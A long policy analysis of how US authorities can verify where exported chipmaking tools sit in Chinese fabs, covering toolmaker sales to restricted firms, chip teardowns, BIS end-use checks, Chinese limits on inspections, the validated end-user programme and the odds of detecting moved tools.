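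Chinese buyers spent $38 billion with the five toolmakers in 2024, or 39 percent of the toolmakers' worldwide revenue. Five restricted chipmakers were among every toolmaker's top 30 Chinese customers between 2022 and 2024: SMIC's Beijing subsidiary, YMTC, SwaySure, PST and SiEn. BIS listed SwaySure, PST and SiEn only in December 2024, so the toolmakers made most of their sales to these three in that period before the listing.

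ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to companies already restricted more than tripled between 2022 and 2024. In 2024 they reached $2.98 billion for ASML and $1.23 billion for Tokyo Electron. The three American companies together sold $786 million to such customers. ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly follow Dutch and Japanese export rules, which allowed many sales that an American company could not make without a licence.

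McGuire told Congress that ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted companies tripled while their overall revenue from China grew by only 50 percent. In the committee's report, however, the 50 percent growth is in the restricted companies' share of that revenue, which implies that revenue from China roughly doubled. The report also gives conflicting figures for American toolmakers' sales to companies restricted at the time. Its main text reports a 56 percent fall, but a footnote describes the same measure as roughly steady, with 16 percent growth.

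The committee suspects that Chinese orders moved from restricted companies to newer ones. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to companies that were already restricted fell by about $900 million. By the committee's percentages, its sales to companies that the US government restricted later, by February 2025, rose from about $0.4 billion to about $3.3 billion. The newer companies may have been buying in place of the older ones or equipping new fabs for themselves. Annual revenue figures cannot distinguish the two.

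#### DUV scanners

The committee's figures on DUV scanners are the most relevant to neighbouring fabs, because some models needed a licence to go to an advanced fab in China but not to a mature one. The most capable DUV machines are immersion scanners, which print finer patterns by filling the gap between lens and wafer with water. China bought 26 percent of the immersion scanners that ASML sold in 2022, 45 percent in 2023 and 70 percent in 2024. McGuire puts China's 2024 total at 90 machines, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022.

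Chinese buyers responded by switching to an older model when the Dutch government restricted exports of ASML's three most advanced immersion models to the whole of China in late 2023. Orders for two of the restricted models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, fell to zero. Orders for the older NXT:1980i, which most Chinese fabs could still buy, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. The NXT:1980i can also make 7-nanometre chips, though less efficiently. McGuire thinks the scanners are almost certainly going mainly to China's leading chipmakers and will form the core of the country's AI chip production. The figures are consistent with this view, but they do not include the buildings where ASML installed the machines.

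All five toolmakers told the committee that they had complied with export controls or had adequate procedures for doing so. Some said sales grew because customers outside China cut their spending in 2023 and the toolmakers then shipped orders that Chinese fabs had been waiting for since 2021 and 2022. ASML also argued that the yield of 3- to 5-nanometre chips made with its best DUV machines would probably be too low to be economical.

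#### Licences without locations

The US government approved some of the sales to SMIC. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates. BIS approved 110 and denied 22, and the rest were pending or had been returned without a decision. Another toolmaker got approval for 39 of its 66 applications, and usually named many SMIC affiliates in a single application. SMIC had been on the Entity List since December 2020, but BIS judged most applications case by case. So an American tool in a listed SMIC fab may be there under a licence, which may have named several possible recipients.

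The sales data also don't show which building a tool is in. Toolmakers reported their largest customers by company, or by subsidiary in SMIC's case, and a subsidiary can run several buildings. Four of the five toolmakers listed other SMIC entities besides the Beijing one among their top customers, including SMIC South, which McGuire says has China's largest 7-nanometre line.

### Taking chips apart

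Chip analysts can often establish what a company can make by examining its chips. They buy a product that contains the chip, open the chip's package, and either strip away the layers or cut through them. They then photograph the structures with an electron microscope and compare the dimensions with those of known processes. This method suits the US thresholds well because they depend on features that an analyst can see or measure in the finished chip.

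Using this method, the analysis firm TechInsights reported in July 2022 that SMIC was shipping bitcoin-mining chips made with 7-nanometre technology (Taipei Times, 2022). SMIC's established process at the time was 14 nanometres, and since late 2020 the United States had barred companies from selling it equipment for 10 nanometres and below without a licence. The finding was strong evidence because it didn't depend on SMIC's honesty or on an unnamed source.

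A chip's structure does not show which building it came from. Chipmakers try to get identical results from every fab that runs the same process, because customers want identical chips. If SMIC sent wafers across a bridge to another building to have a few layers added and then brought them back, the finished chips would look the same as if the wafers had never left the first building.

An analyst normally can't work out which company's etcher cut a particular feature on a chip. *U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor* (Koc and Hawkins, 2024) reported that Huawei and SMIC had relied on American technology to make an advanced chip in 2023, citing people familiar with the matter. Even a reliable list of the tools would not prove a violation, because a fab may have bought them before the export controls began or under a licence.

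Analysts sometimes have to establish who made a chip before they can use it to draw conclusions about a Chinese fab. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei used other Chinese companies to obtain thousands of advanced wafers from TSMC. An advanced chip in a Huawei product could therefore have been made in Taiwan.

Production estimates are too uncertain to show whether a company is making advanced chips in a second building. In principle, investigators could combine them with teardowns to check whether the company sold more advanced chips than its known advanced building could make. Any excess would have to come from another building, a stockpile or a foreign supplier. The committee quotes three estimates of Huawei's AI chip production in 2025: at most 200,000 from the US government, the equivalent of 250,000 of its top model from press reports, and 800,000 from SemiAnalysis. They do not all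 count the same thing, and the highest includes chips that depended on stockpiled parts. Because the estimates differ by a factor of four, a second building could make many chips without anyone outside noticing.

### From opportunity to proof

To prove that an owner had moved a tool, an investigator would have to identify the machine, know which building its supplier delivered it to, and later find it in a different one. If the owner had moved the wafers instead, the investigator would need the machine's production history. Satellite images, ownership records, national sales totals and teardowns supply none of this. Together they can establish a motive and an opportunity, by showing that a company makes advanced chips, that it or an affiliate has a mature fab nearby, and that the mature fab could buy suitable tools.

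A diversion large enough to be useful could also be small compared with ordinary purchases. By the rough calculation in the previous section, 16 immersion scanners could support 50,000 advanced wafers a month. That is less than a fifth of the 90 that China bought in 2024 alone, so nobody could detect their movement from the national total.

Sales figures for each building would allow a better test. Suppose that SMIC's Lingang fab reached its planned 100,000 wafers a month, and that each 28-nanometre wafer needed 10 passes through an immersion scanner. At about 95,900 passes a month per machine, the fab would need 11 scanners. If ASML had delivered 20, an investigator would have reason to ask what the other nine were for. The owner might have a good answer, such as a planned expansion or a wish to buy before the rules tightened. A real investigation would need the fab's actual output and the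 actual number of passes per wafer.

ASML knows where it delivered its scanners and each fab's owner knows what they process, but neither publishes the figures by building. The US government can sometimes identify buyers and intended recipients, which satellite images cannot show. In September 2025, for example, it added two companies to the Entity List for acquiring equipment for SMIC fabs in Beijing that were already on the list, The Express Tribune reported.

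## US government end-use checks

US officials can sometimes enter Chinese fabs, which satellite analysts cannot do. In end-use checks, officials visit foreign companies that receive American goods to confirm who has the goods and how they are being used. An official who finds a tool and reads its serial number can confirm its location that day. However, these visits require the consent of China's Ministry of Commerce, which has at times allowed none for years.

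The International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Controls*, a guide for American companies selling to China, describes two kinds of end-use check. Officials make a pre-licence check before BIS decides on an export, to find out whether the buyer is genuine and reliable. They make a post-shipment verification after delivery, and only this check can locate a tool. US rules let BIS check goods that needed no licence, so it can at least ask to see an ordinary tool in a mature fab.

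### From selection to rating

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) sets out how BIS organises a post-shipment check. GAO's *Export Controls* (2004), a report by the agency that audits the federal government for Congress, adds detail on the visit itself. In China the process goes roughly as follows:

1. BIS specialists search shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for risky shipments, buyers or destinations.
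2. They notify an export control officer, a BIS official stationed abroad, and the US side asks the Chinese commerce ministry to allow a visit.
3. The officer goes to the site, tries to account for the whole shipment, and compares its use with what the licence says. BIS's guidelines also tell the officer to note evasive answers.
4. A specialist recommends a rating and a supervisor reviews it.

Export control officers do not make all end-use visits. In the early 2000s, special agents based in the United States made most visits worldwide, and embassy staff made others. The US government has classified its understanding with China about visits, so the rules on who attends for the Chinese side are not public.

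BIS special agents can make arrests and seize goods in the United States, but during a check abroad they cannot conduct investigations and see only what the company agrees to show them. Under the guidelines, the most important task is to inspect the goods or the records of what happened to them, so a visit could involve only paperwork.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed 428 checks that officials had made in eight countries, including China, between 2000 and 2002. In 104 cases, officials had visited the importer's premises instead of the user's. In 62 cases, they had given a favourable rating without seeing the item. Some of those items were portable, such as thermal cameras that salespeople had taken on trips. A chipmaking tool is easier to locate, but only if the officer can enter the right building.

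BIS now gives each check one of three ratings. A favourable rating means the user is complying with the licence and the regulations, and BIS takes no further action. An unfavourable rating means the officer found signs of a breach, such as goods in the wrong place or held by the wrong party. BIS rates a check "unverified" if the officer could not complete it, for example because the company refused entry to part of the site. After an unfavourable or unverified result, specialists should add the company to an internal watch list so that licensing staff examine its later purchases more closely. An unfavourable result should also lead to a preliminary investigation.

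The consequences of an unfavourable check used to be weak. In 2004 a senior Commerce official told GAO that such a check was only the opinion of two people, and others said that no closed enforcement case had begun with a post-shipment check.

### The understanding with China

China did not permit post-shipment checks before June 1998, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999). That month it signed a memorandum with the United States that allowed some visits. According to the Commerce Department, US officials had made 100 end-use checks in China by 2000. Most of the early visits concerned high-performance computers, because Congress had ordered checks on those.

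GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reported that the US officials responsible for end-use checks in China had not made any on chipmaking equipment in five years. In fiscal years 1997 to 2000, the government reviewed applications to export nearly $1.6 billion worth of chipmaking equipment and materials to China and denied less than 1 percent by value. It relied instead on licence conditions, which often limited how small the features on the buyer's chips could be, but officials did not visit the fabs to check that buyers complied.

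About 700 other checks were outstanding at the time. The Commerce Department's head of export enforcement had testified that the Chinese government dictated the schedule. Most of the visits it allowed were to check computers that the United States had since stopped controlling, while checks on the goods that worried BIS most had to wait. More American staff alone would not have cleared this backlog.

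In April 2004 the governments reached the understanding on which later visits have relied. Three of its terms are public:

- It lays down procedures for visits and a way for the two governments to consult when problems arise, according to the Commerce Department's *U.S., China Reach Agreement on Export Controls, Trade Promotion* (2004).
- It lets the United States make more checks than before, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2008).
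- It requires an End-User Statement for the shipment that officials want to see. China's commerce ministry issues this document, which identifies the buyer and the intended use.

The third term matters most for neighbouring fabs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *People's Republic of China (PRC) End-User Statement* ties the statement to licence applications, and for most controlled goods the requirement starts at $50,000. If a supplier can send a tool to a mature building without a licence, there is no application to attach a statement to. BIS had this problem in 2008 with pre-approved sites, which also buy without individual licences, and had to ask them to obtain statements voluntarily. Unless the governments have since changed the terms, the understanding works least well for tools that an owner can buy without a licence for a mature building and then move next door.

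The 2004 agreement improved access for a time. Six months later Kenneth Juster, then head of BIS, said that teams were making their visits on schedule and had found no diversions (USINFO, *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says*, 2004). But in 2008 GAO still described checks on chip equipment as limited. Between fiscal years 2002 and 2007 the Commerce Department approved 1,466 licences for chipmaking equipment and materials for China, and 903 of them carried a condition requiring a check. The department would not let GAO publish the number of checks completed, arguing that the figure would help violators.

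### Making refusal expensive

Until 2022, a company suffered little harm if a Chinese ministry blocked a visit. BIS changed this that October, alongside its first controls on advanced chip production. The new policy has two stages, according to a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. If a government's inaction prevents a check for 60 days after the request, BIS adds the company to the Unverified List, its public list of foreign parties whose legitimacy it could not confirm. If the government keeps refusing, a further 60-day process can move the company to the Entity List. A company could therefore reach the Entity List about four months after the request without having refused anything itself.

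The Unverified List is mainly a nuisance. Suppliers to a listed company can no longer use licence exceptions, must file export data, and must collect a signed statement from the company before they ship goods that need no licence. The Entity List is far more serious for a fab because it imposes a licence requirement.

The memory maker YMTC was the best-known chipmaker to enter this process. BIS put it on the Unverified List in October 2022, along with 30 other Chinese organisations. On 6 December Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, said that China's commerce ministry had become more forthcoming about checks, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China, Expects No Big Changes*. He would not say whether officials had visited any particular company. BIS moved YMTC to the Entity List later that month. The timing fits the policy, but BIS can list a company for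 other reasons, so the move does not show that a visit failed.

Estevez cautioned that BIS had seen such changes of attitude before, and that success would depend on how long this one lasted. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024) reported written Senate testimony from Kevin Kurland, a senior BIS enforcement official. He said that China had allowed no checks for more than two years before the policy, and that BIS completed over 130 there in the year after it. In August 2023 the two governments also held talks on export enforcement, at which US officials explained how they expected checks to happen, according to Export Compliance Daily (2023).

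The threat of listing has little force against SMIC and YMTC, which are already on the Entity List. An unlisted mature-node fab that depends on American tools and parts has a strong reason to want the ministry to approve a check. This is useful because an official looking for a diverted tool would often start at such a fab. But each time BIS lists a company, it loses some of its leverage to get into that company's buildings.

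### How many checks, and by whom

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General published the number of post-shipment checks that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong together.

| Fiscal year | Checks approved | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Exports per check (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 | 1.57 million | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 84 | 2.07 million | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 62 | 2.02 million | 32,600 |
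| 2023 | 238 | 1.91 million | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 174 | 1.79 million | 10,300 |

BIS approved 642 checks over the five years, or about one for every 14,600 exports. This ratio understates coverage, since most exports are ordinary goods that don't need inspection. The auditors did not publish a figure for chipmaking tools.

Most of the checks counted in 2021 and 2022 were probably in Hong Kong, which would explain why the totals seem to conflict with Kurland's statement that China was allowing no checks. Hong Kong's authorities did not require notice of a visit when GAO asked in 2003. Other checks may have been delayed until access improved, or ended with an unverified rating. The combined figures are therefore a poor measure of access to mainland fabs before 2023. The jump to 238 in fiscal 2023 supports Kurland's account of the change, but approvals fell by 27 percent the following year.

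BIS also failed to follow up on some of the checks it had approved. The auditors found 99 still open in its database. Nobody had carried out 23 of them, which concerned goods worth $1.75 million in total, too little to include a modern immersion scanner. For most of the other 76, an officer had made the visit but a specialist had not rated the check and sent it for closure on time. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year. As a result, BIS left companies off its watch list after 13 checks with unsatisfactory results and did not open a preliminary investigation after 5 checks.

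Managers learned of the problem from the auditors. The database cannot alert anyone to an overdue check, so supervisors must search the records one by one. BIS accepted the recommendations in May 2026 but objected to the broader finding that it had not done enough to enforce controls on China, on the grounds that checks are only one part of its enforcement work.

#### Officers and money

In 2004 BIS had five attachés worldwide to arrange and conduct checks, including one in Beijing and one in Hong Kong, according to USINFO. Its export control officers now work in seven overseas locations. The International Trade Administration lists two telephone numbers for the officers in Beijing, which suggests a small office.

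The BIS budget rose by 23 percent to $235 million in fiscal year 2026, with a plan to double the number of officers abroad, according to a column by the Japanese company TIMEWELL. BIS asked for another 40 overseas officers for fiscal 2027, the legal news site Mondaq reported. Extra officers would help with preparation and follow-up, and they could visit more companies in countries that let them travel freely. In mainland China, the number of visits also depends on how many the ministry allows, as it did in 2002.

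### Access in 2026

Chinese law now gives the ministry a formal veto over such visits, with penalties for companies that ignore it. The rule dates from October 2007, when the ministry announced that Chinese organisations could not host foreign officials for export-control interviews or investigations without its permission. A regulation in force since December 2024 puts a similar ban into a national code on export controls. *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the details.

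Under Article 38, a Chinese citizen or organisation that receives a foreign government's request for a visit or on-site inspection related to export controls must report it to the ministry immediately. It may not accept, or promise to accept, without the ministry's consent. Violators face a warning and a fine of up to 500,000 yuan (about $74,000) under Article 43, rising to as much as 3 million yuan (about $440,000) in serious cases. In the most serious cases, the authorities can order the company to suspend operations. A large chipmaker could afford the fines but not a shutdown. According to TIMEWELL, a Chinese reporting scheme set up in 2026 also lets people report anyone who accepts a foreign inspection without authorisation.

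The regulation still lets the ministry approve checks, and the US policy of October 2022 gives it a reason to. But a fab manager with nothing to hide can no longer safely invite an American official in to resolve a doubt, so a refusal is weak evidence of wrongdoing. BIS may have to list a company that was willing to cooperate.

The same regulation gives the ministry its own inspection powers. A Chinese importer that obtains an end-user document must keep the promises it made and accept the ministry's supervision. If it breaks those promises, it can be fined up to five times its revenue from the breach. The ministry could therefore look for a missing tool itself, but it may not want to find one, or to tell Washington if it did, because the Chinese government wants its chipmakers to succeed.

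The latest public count is for fiscal 2024, which ended two months before the regulation took effect, so it is hard to tell whether access has improved or worsened since. In 2026, US officials can lawfully enter a Chinese fab with the ministry's permission, but there is no public figure for how often they do.

### What an official can learn in a cleanroom

An official without engineering training can check a tool's serial number by comparing the number the supplier provides with the plate on the machine. If the numbers differ, the official cannot complete the check until someone explains why. Many etchers and deposition tools consist of several chambers around a shared frame, so the official should check each chamber's serial number too, in case the owner has moved one and left the rest.

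The official also has to be sure which building it is, by comparing the route from the gate with a site plan or satellite image. A careful visitor could notice other useful things on the way:

- whether the tool is connected and running, or merely parked there
- whether the ceiling track continues through a wall towards the building next door
- whether there are gaps in a row of tools, with capped gas and power lines where a machine used to stand.

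A gap is only a reason to ask a question.

Finding out what the tool makes is much harder. A visitor can't tell a wafer for 28-nanometre chips from one for 14-nanometre chips, or count the layers in a memory chip, with the naked eye. A process engineer could learn more by asking to see the recipes on the tool or measurements from the fab's electron microscopes, but would still be seeing the products that the owner chose to run that day.

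To cover the months between visits, the official would need the production software's history for the tool. The official could pick a past week on the spot, ask for every batch the tool processed that week, and trace a few back to where they started. A batch that arrived half-finished from another building would stand out. The guidelines direct officials to records of where goods went, which is a much smaller request than a fab's production history. Chipmakers guard their recipes and customer lists closely, and the official has no power to compel them to share that history.

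BIS has sent experts at least once. In February 2003, a team of engineers from the Commerce and Defense departments spent a day studying the chipmaking tools covered by a licence and how to tell whether the buyer was using them properly. They then examined the equipment in China and concluded that the company had complied with the licence conditions, according to GAO. So a well-prepared team can check a specific condition on specific equipment. It would be harder to rule out that any part of a mature fab had processed advanced wafers from the fab next door.

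When GAO surveyed the special agents who made checks between 2000 and 2002, more than three-quarters of the 26 who replied had received no training in electronics or several other fields. Those fields accounted for 89 percent of the checks in the countries of most concern. BIS responded with a one-day course before each trip, which is probably enough for an agent to learn to recognise an etcher and find its serial number.

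### Looking for five missing tools

Suppose that a mature fab has 200 licensed tools and that its owner has moved 5 of them to the advanced building next door. An inspector arrives with the complete list, picks 20 tools at random and asks to see each one. The inspector will find nothing wrong if all five missing tools happen to be among the 180 that nobody asked about:

180/200 × 179/199 × 178/198 × 177/197 × 176/196 ≈ 0.59

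Suppose a fab campus should have 200 tools, the owner has moved five of them elsewhere, and an inspector looks for 20 chosen at random. The chance that the sample includes none of the missing tools is 180/200 × 179/199 × 178/198 × 177/197 × 176/196, or about 59 percent. The first fraction is the chance that one particular missing tool escapes the sample, and each later fraction is the chance that another escapes, given that the previous ones did. The inspector has about a 41 percent chance of finding at least one tool missing, and would have to look for 74 tools to raise that to 90 percent. If the owner had moved only one tool, a sample of 20 would catch it one time in ten.

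A 41 percent chance of detection might well deter an owner who has a lot to lose, and a second visit with a fresh sample would raise it to 66 percent if the tools were still away. But the example favours the inspector by assuming a list of everything in the fab, whereas BIS usually begins with a shipment that looks suspicious. For tools that needed no licence, BIS would have to build the list from other records. Export filings would help, because American exporters must file data on almost all shipments of listed goods to China, licensed or not, but these filings do not cover a scanner that ASML ships from the Netherlands.

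Advance notice further lowers the inspector's chance of finding that tools are missing. If the owner has time to bring back three of the five missing tools, that chance falls from 41 to 19 percent, and if all five return it falls to zero. Moving a tool takes perhaps three weeks, and under the 2022 policy BIS waits 60 days before it penalises a company for a blocked check. An owner could therefore return the tools in time, but it would lose weeks of production on each one, and would lose weeks more if it moved them out again after the visit.

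Telling the owner which tools will be checked weakens an inspection even more than announcing its date. If the inspector has to submit the list of 20 tools in advance, there is a 59 percent chance that none of the five missing tools is on it, and otherwise the owner needs to bring back only the missing tools that are listed. An inspector who must announce the date should at least choose the tools on arrival. This would still not catch an owner who left the tools in place and brought advanced wafers to them, because the owner could stop the deliveries on the morning of the visit.

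## On-site reviews of pre-approved fabs

BIS's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007) introduced the validated end-user programme, in which the US government examines a plant in China in advance. An ordinary end-use check, by contrast, is prompted by concern about a particular shipment. The government publishes the approved plant's name and address and a list of items that suppliers can send there without a licence for each shipment. In return, the plant agrees to keep records and admit American officials to review them. Several foreign-owned fabs that make advanced chips in China relied on this arrangement until the end of 2025.

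### How a site qualifies

A plant, or a supplier on its behalf, applies in writing. The application describes the plant's owners and business, the items it wants, the addresses where it will use them and its system for tracking them. Commerce Department staff check the applicant's record, ask whether the items suit the stated use, and consult intelligence agencies. The End-User Review Committee, with members from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, then decides. According to GAO, the committee must be unanimous to approve a site but can remove one by a majority vote.

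Approval covers only the listed items at the listed addresses. BIS's *Validated End-User Program FAQs* state that a company may not move an item to another of its own sites unless BIS has approved that site too. This is clearer than the general rules on in-country transfers, which leave some moves within a company uncertain. The program's regulation is less clear than the FAQs. It allows a company to use items at its own facility in an "eligible destination" and defines China as one, so the phrase could cover any plant the company owns there. The FAQs, however, use the phrase for a particular approved plant.

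An approved address can contain several buildings. Samsung's entry gave a street number in Xi'an, and SK Hynix's gave a lot in an industrial zone in Wuxi. An owner who moved a tool between buildings at one of these addresses would apparently have stayed within the approval.

Under the application template, companies are to record the quantity and value of what they receive, the specific location it went to and what became of it. Suppliers must give the site written notice of each shipment or group of shipments. Companies that re-export items from a third country must report the quantities, values and control categories to BIS every year. The regulation does not require serial numbers in any of these reports. An official could learn from them that a site had received four etchers, but would need the fab's own records to identify the individual machines.

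The site must use the items only for civilian purposes and promptly report any material change. BIS also sends each site an approval letter with confidential conditions. GAO found that these conditions could limit the kinds of chips the site made with the items, or require it to screen its customers. An official who compared the customer list with the fab's orders could learn something about what the fab was making with the tools.

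Under an ordinary licence, the supplier answers to BIS and has to pass the conditions on to its customer. A validated end-user makes its promises to the US government directly. The approval has no expiry date, but BIS can revoke it at any time.

### GAO's 2008 audit

GAO examined the programme between October 2007 and September 2008. It studied the rules and licensing data, interviewed officials from four US departments and China's commerce ministry, and visited all three companies that could receive chipmaking equipment or materials under the programme: the chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong NEC, and Applied Materials China, a subsidiary of the American toolmaker. GAO was auditing the Commerce Department's ability to check these sites, and did not report tracing any tools itself.

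There was little equipment to trace, because by June 2008 only one of the three companies had received anything under the programme. About 6 percent of US exports of chipmaking equipment to China went through the programme in its first nine months. One company was still upgrading its administrative systems, and another blamed a slump in the industry. The third said that some suppliers preferred to use their existing licences rather than deal with the End-User Statements that Commerce had begun to request.

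Commerce planned to review each site's records every six months, and to include export filings once shipments began. The committee could then order a visit if the records justified one. Commerce had called these on-site reviews critical to its support for the programme, but it approved the first sites without agreeing with China on terms for visits. The Chinese ministry responded by asking Commerce to approve no more sites until the two governments had agreed on terms. Commerce requested one review under the 2004 understanding on end-use checks, but the two sides postponed it. GAO mentions no completed review.

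The American side had not settled how to carry out a review either. Committee members received draft procedures for choosing sites in April 2008, ten months after the programme began, and their agencies had still not agreed on them by September. Commerce's export control officer in Beijing told the auditors that she knew of no procedures for conducting a visit.

GAO recommended that Commerce suspend the programme in China until it had both an agreement on visits and procedures for conducting them. Commerce rejected GAO's premise that the department lacked an adequate way to oversee the exports. It argued that the 2004 understanding covered all export-control inspections in China, and that it was negotiating a separate agreement only to spare companies cumbersome paperwork. It also said that it had general procedures but had to tailor the details to each site.

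Commerce was right that a legal route existed, and a Chinese official had told GAO that the ministry would accept visits under the 2004 terms. But this route worked only if the companies volunteered to obtain the statements. GAO also noted that the selection procedures were still drafts and that Commerce had refused to give it a copy. GAO's argument was stronger, because the programme had been running for more than a year and its main safeguard was still untested.

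Commerce also objected to GAO's description of the approved companies as "trusted". It preferred "pre-screened" or "authorized", because the companies had gone through a rigorous review. GAO replied that Commerce officials had used "trusted" themselves, including in testimony to Congress that April.

#### The agreement of January 2009

The two governments reached an agreement for on-site reviews in January 2009, and on 13 January Commerce announced that the programme was fully in effect. Commerce officials told GAO that they had begun reviewing sites, and GAO marked both parts of its recommendation as implemented. The agreement is classified, so outsiders cannot tell how much notice a site receives, who chooses the tools to inspect or whether officials may see production records.

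BIS's FAQs state that officials visited approved sites during the programme's first three years (2007 to 2010), but do not give the number of visits or any findings. China's consent to a review procedure was an improvement on 2008, but it is weak evidence of where any tool is located, because BIS does not appear to have published the results of any review.

### Four foreign-owned fabs

The programme became much more important after the United States restricted exports to advanced fabs in October 2022. The South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix had large plants in China. BIS gave them waivers, then widened their validated end-user approvals in October 2023, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Says VEU Program Is Loophole* (2025).

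The 2023 rule (Federal Register, 2023) let Samsung's Xi'an fab receive any item under US jurisdiction that it needed to develop or make NAND memory, except EUV equipment and related parts, software and technology. SK Hynix's Wuxi fab received the same permission for DRAM. BIS also exempted both sites from its restrictions on advanced-node production. Samsung could therefore install an American etcher at the listed address whether the line made 96-layer memory or memory well beyond the 128-layer threshold.

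The approvals came with conditions, which BIS's *Commerce Issues Rule to Strengthen National Security Partnership* (2023) lists as prior US approval of customers, requirements for protecting technology, and roadmaps, besides the usual records, reports and reviews. BIS officials could use a roadmap to see what a fab planned to make and compare that plan with the tools it ordered.

SK Hynix's other large plant, in Dalian, was still on the list under Intel's name in August 2025, although SK Hynix had completed its purchase earlier that year. The outdated name does not show that anyone failed to report the sale, but a supplier or inspector who relied on the public list would have had the wrong owner.

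TSMC's Nanjing fab also had validated end-user status. heise's *Fab in China* reports that the fab makes chips at 16 nanometres and older nodes and brought in about 2.4 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2024. Its 16-nanometre production makes it an advanced fab under US rules.

| Site and owner | Main product | Until the end of 2025 | Reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi'an, Samsung | NAND | Validated end-user, everything except EUV | Annual licence |
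| Wuxi, SK Hynix | DRAM | Validated end-user, everything except EUV | Annual licence |
| Dalian, SK Hynix | NAND | Validated end-user, listed under Intel's name | Delay in approving tools for an expansion |
| Nanjing, TSMC | Logic, 16 nanometres and older | Validated end-user | Annual licence |

### Why BIS withdrew the approvals

BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed the Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian plants from the programme, effective 31 December 2025. TSMC's approval ended on the same day, although the notice did not name the company. The notice reports the committee's decision but gives no reason, and it does not mention a missing tool, a failed review or a breach of conditions.

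In the press release explaining its decision, *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), BIS called the programme a loophole that let a few foreign companies equip Chinese fabs without licences when no American-owned fab could do so. BIS said it would grant the companies licences to run their existing fabs, but not to expand capacity or upgrade technology. The decision was about competition and how far foreign fabs in China should advance, so it is not evidence of whether the reviews had worked.

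China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, called the withdrawal selfish. This suggests that the ministry valued the approvals, which would have given it a reason to let American officials visit. The programme itself still exists, and the eCFR, the US government's online copy of its regulations, still has a section for the list of approved sites and another for data centres.

### Annual licences

BIS expected the withdrawal to add about 1,000 licence applications a year. Each application would have recorded a planned sale, including the item and its intended recipient. The companies wanted something faster, and within days US officials had proposed a "site license" to their South Korean counterparts. Deccan Chronicle's *US Weighs Annual China Chip Supply Approvals for Samsung, Hynix* reports that this licence would cover exact quantities of restricted equipment, parts and materials.

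In December 2025 the United States granted Samsung and SK Hynix annual licences to bring chipmaking tools into their Chinese plants in 2026 (The Star, *US approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*, 2025). TSMC received one for its Nanjing site and told Reuters that suppliers could ship controlled American items there without individual licences (Jin and Lee, *US grants annual approval to TSMC for chipmaking tool exports to China*, 2025). The old approval also allowed this, and the main difference is that the new licence expires.

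The licences are not public, so it is unclear whether they kept the exact quantities in the proposal. If they did, an inspector could check the tools on site against them. For example, if a licence allowed 30 etchers and the suppliers reported delivering all 30, an inspector who found only 27 would know that three were unaccounted for. The old approval set no public limit on numbers, so an inspector would have had to work out the total from suppliers' records. Annual renewal also gives BIS a chance to ask where the previous year's tools are, although it has not said whether it does so.

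BIS seems either to have become more flexible about upgrades or to define them narrowly. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reported in August that both companies were spending more on equipment and upgrading existing NAND lines in China through 2027. In October, Samsung told Reuters that it was modernising its plant in close cooperation with Washington, according to Kommersant's *Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов* (2026). Some of the new tools may also come from outside US jurisdiction.

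Getting approval to expand has been harder. In November, AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) reported that US officials had held up approval of American equipment for a larger Dalian plant. SK Hynix argued that the extra output would help pay for its planned factories in New York. The article does not connect the delay to any doubt about where SK Hynix installs its tools. BIS can evidently delay or refuse a licence for reasons unrelated to compliance, so neither an approval nor a refusal is strong evidence of what inspectors have found.

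### What makes these fabs easier to check

If a fab has a foreign parent, BIS could also check the parent's records. Samsung's head office in South Korea presumably keeps its own records of the group's assets and spending and each fab's output. An official could compare these with the records in Xi'an, and a manager who wanted to hide a missing tool would have to falsify both. BIS could request the head office's records without sending anyone to China, although Chinese restrictions on sharing data might limit what the parent could hand over. BIS could also go through the South Korean government, since it took part in the talks that led to the 2023 approvals.

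Visits to pre-approved fabs differ less from visits to Chinese-owned ones. The company that runs the Xi'an fab is a Chinese subsidiary, so it probably needs the commerce ministry's permission to receive an American official, as a Chinese-owned fab does.

The parent companies also have a lot to lose. RCR Wireless' *US mulls conditional chip approvals for Korean firms* reports that Samsung and SK Hynix make up to 40 percent of their NAND and DRAM in China. Both also buy American tools for their fabs at home, so a serious violation in Xi'an or Wuxi could damage the whole group. They have little reason to take the risk, because the United States already allows them to make advanced chips at these sites. Samsung would also gain little by passing a good etcher to a Chinese competitor.

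For these fabs, BIS mostly needs to know whether a tool has left the site and whether the chips go to acceptable customers. The tool's exact building matters less. An owner selling old equipment after an upgrade is a more plausible problem than an owner secretly moving it next door. The validated end-user rules required BIS authorisation for such a sale, and the record of what became of each item should have shown it.

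### Would it work for Chinese-owned fabs?

SMIC and Hua Hong NEC were two of the first three sites that BIS approved for chipmaking equipment or materials under its validated end-user programme. In 2008 Commerce insisted that none of the first five validated end-users was really a Chinese company, since two were subsidiaries of American companies, two were joint ventures, and SMIC had shares traded in New York and Hong Kong. Since then Commerce has added SMIC to the Entity List and stopped some shipments to two Hua Hong plants. These events show how much a company's position can change after the US government has vetted it, which is a good argument for approvals that expire. They don't show that either company misused anything it received under the programme.

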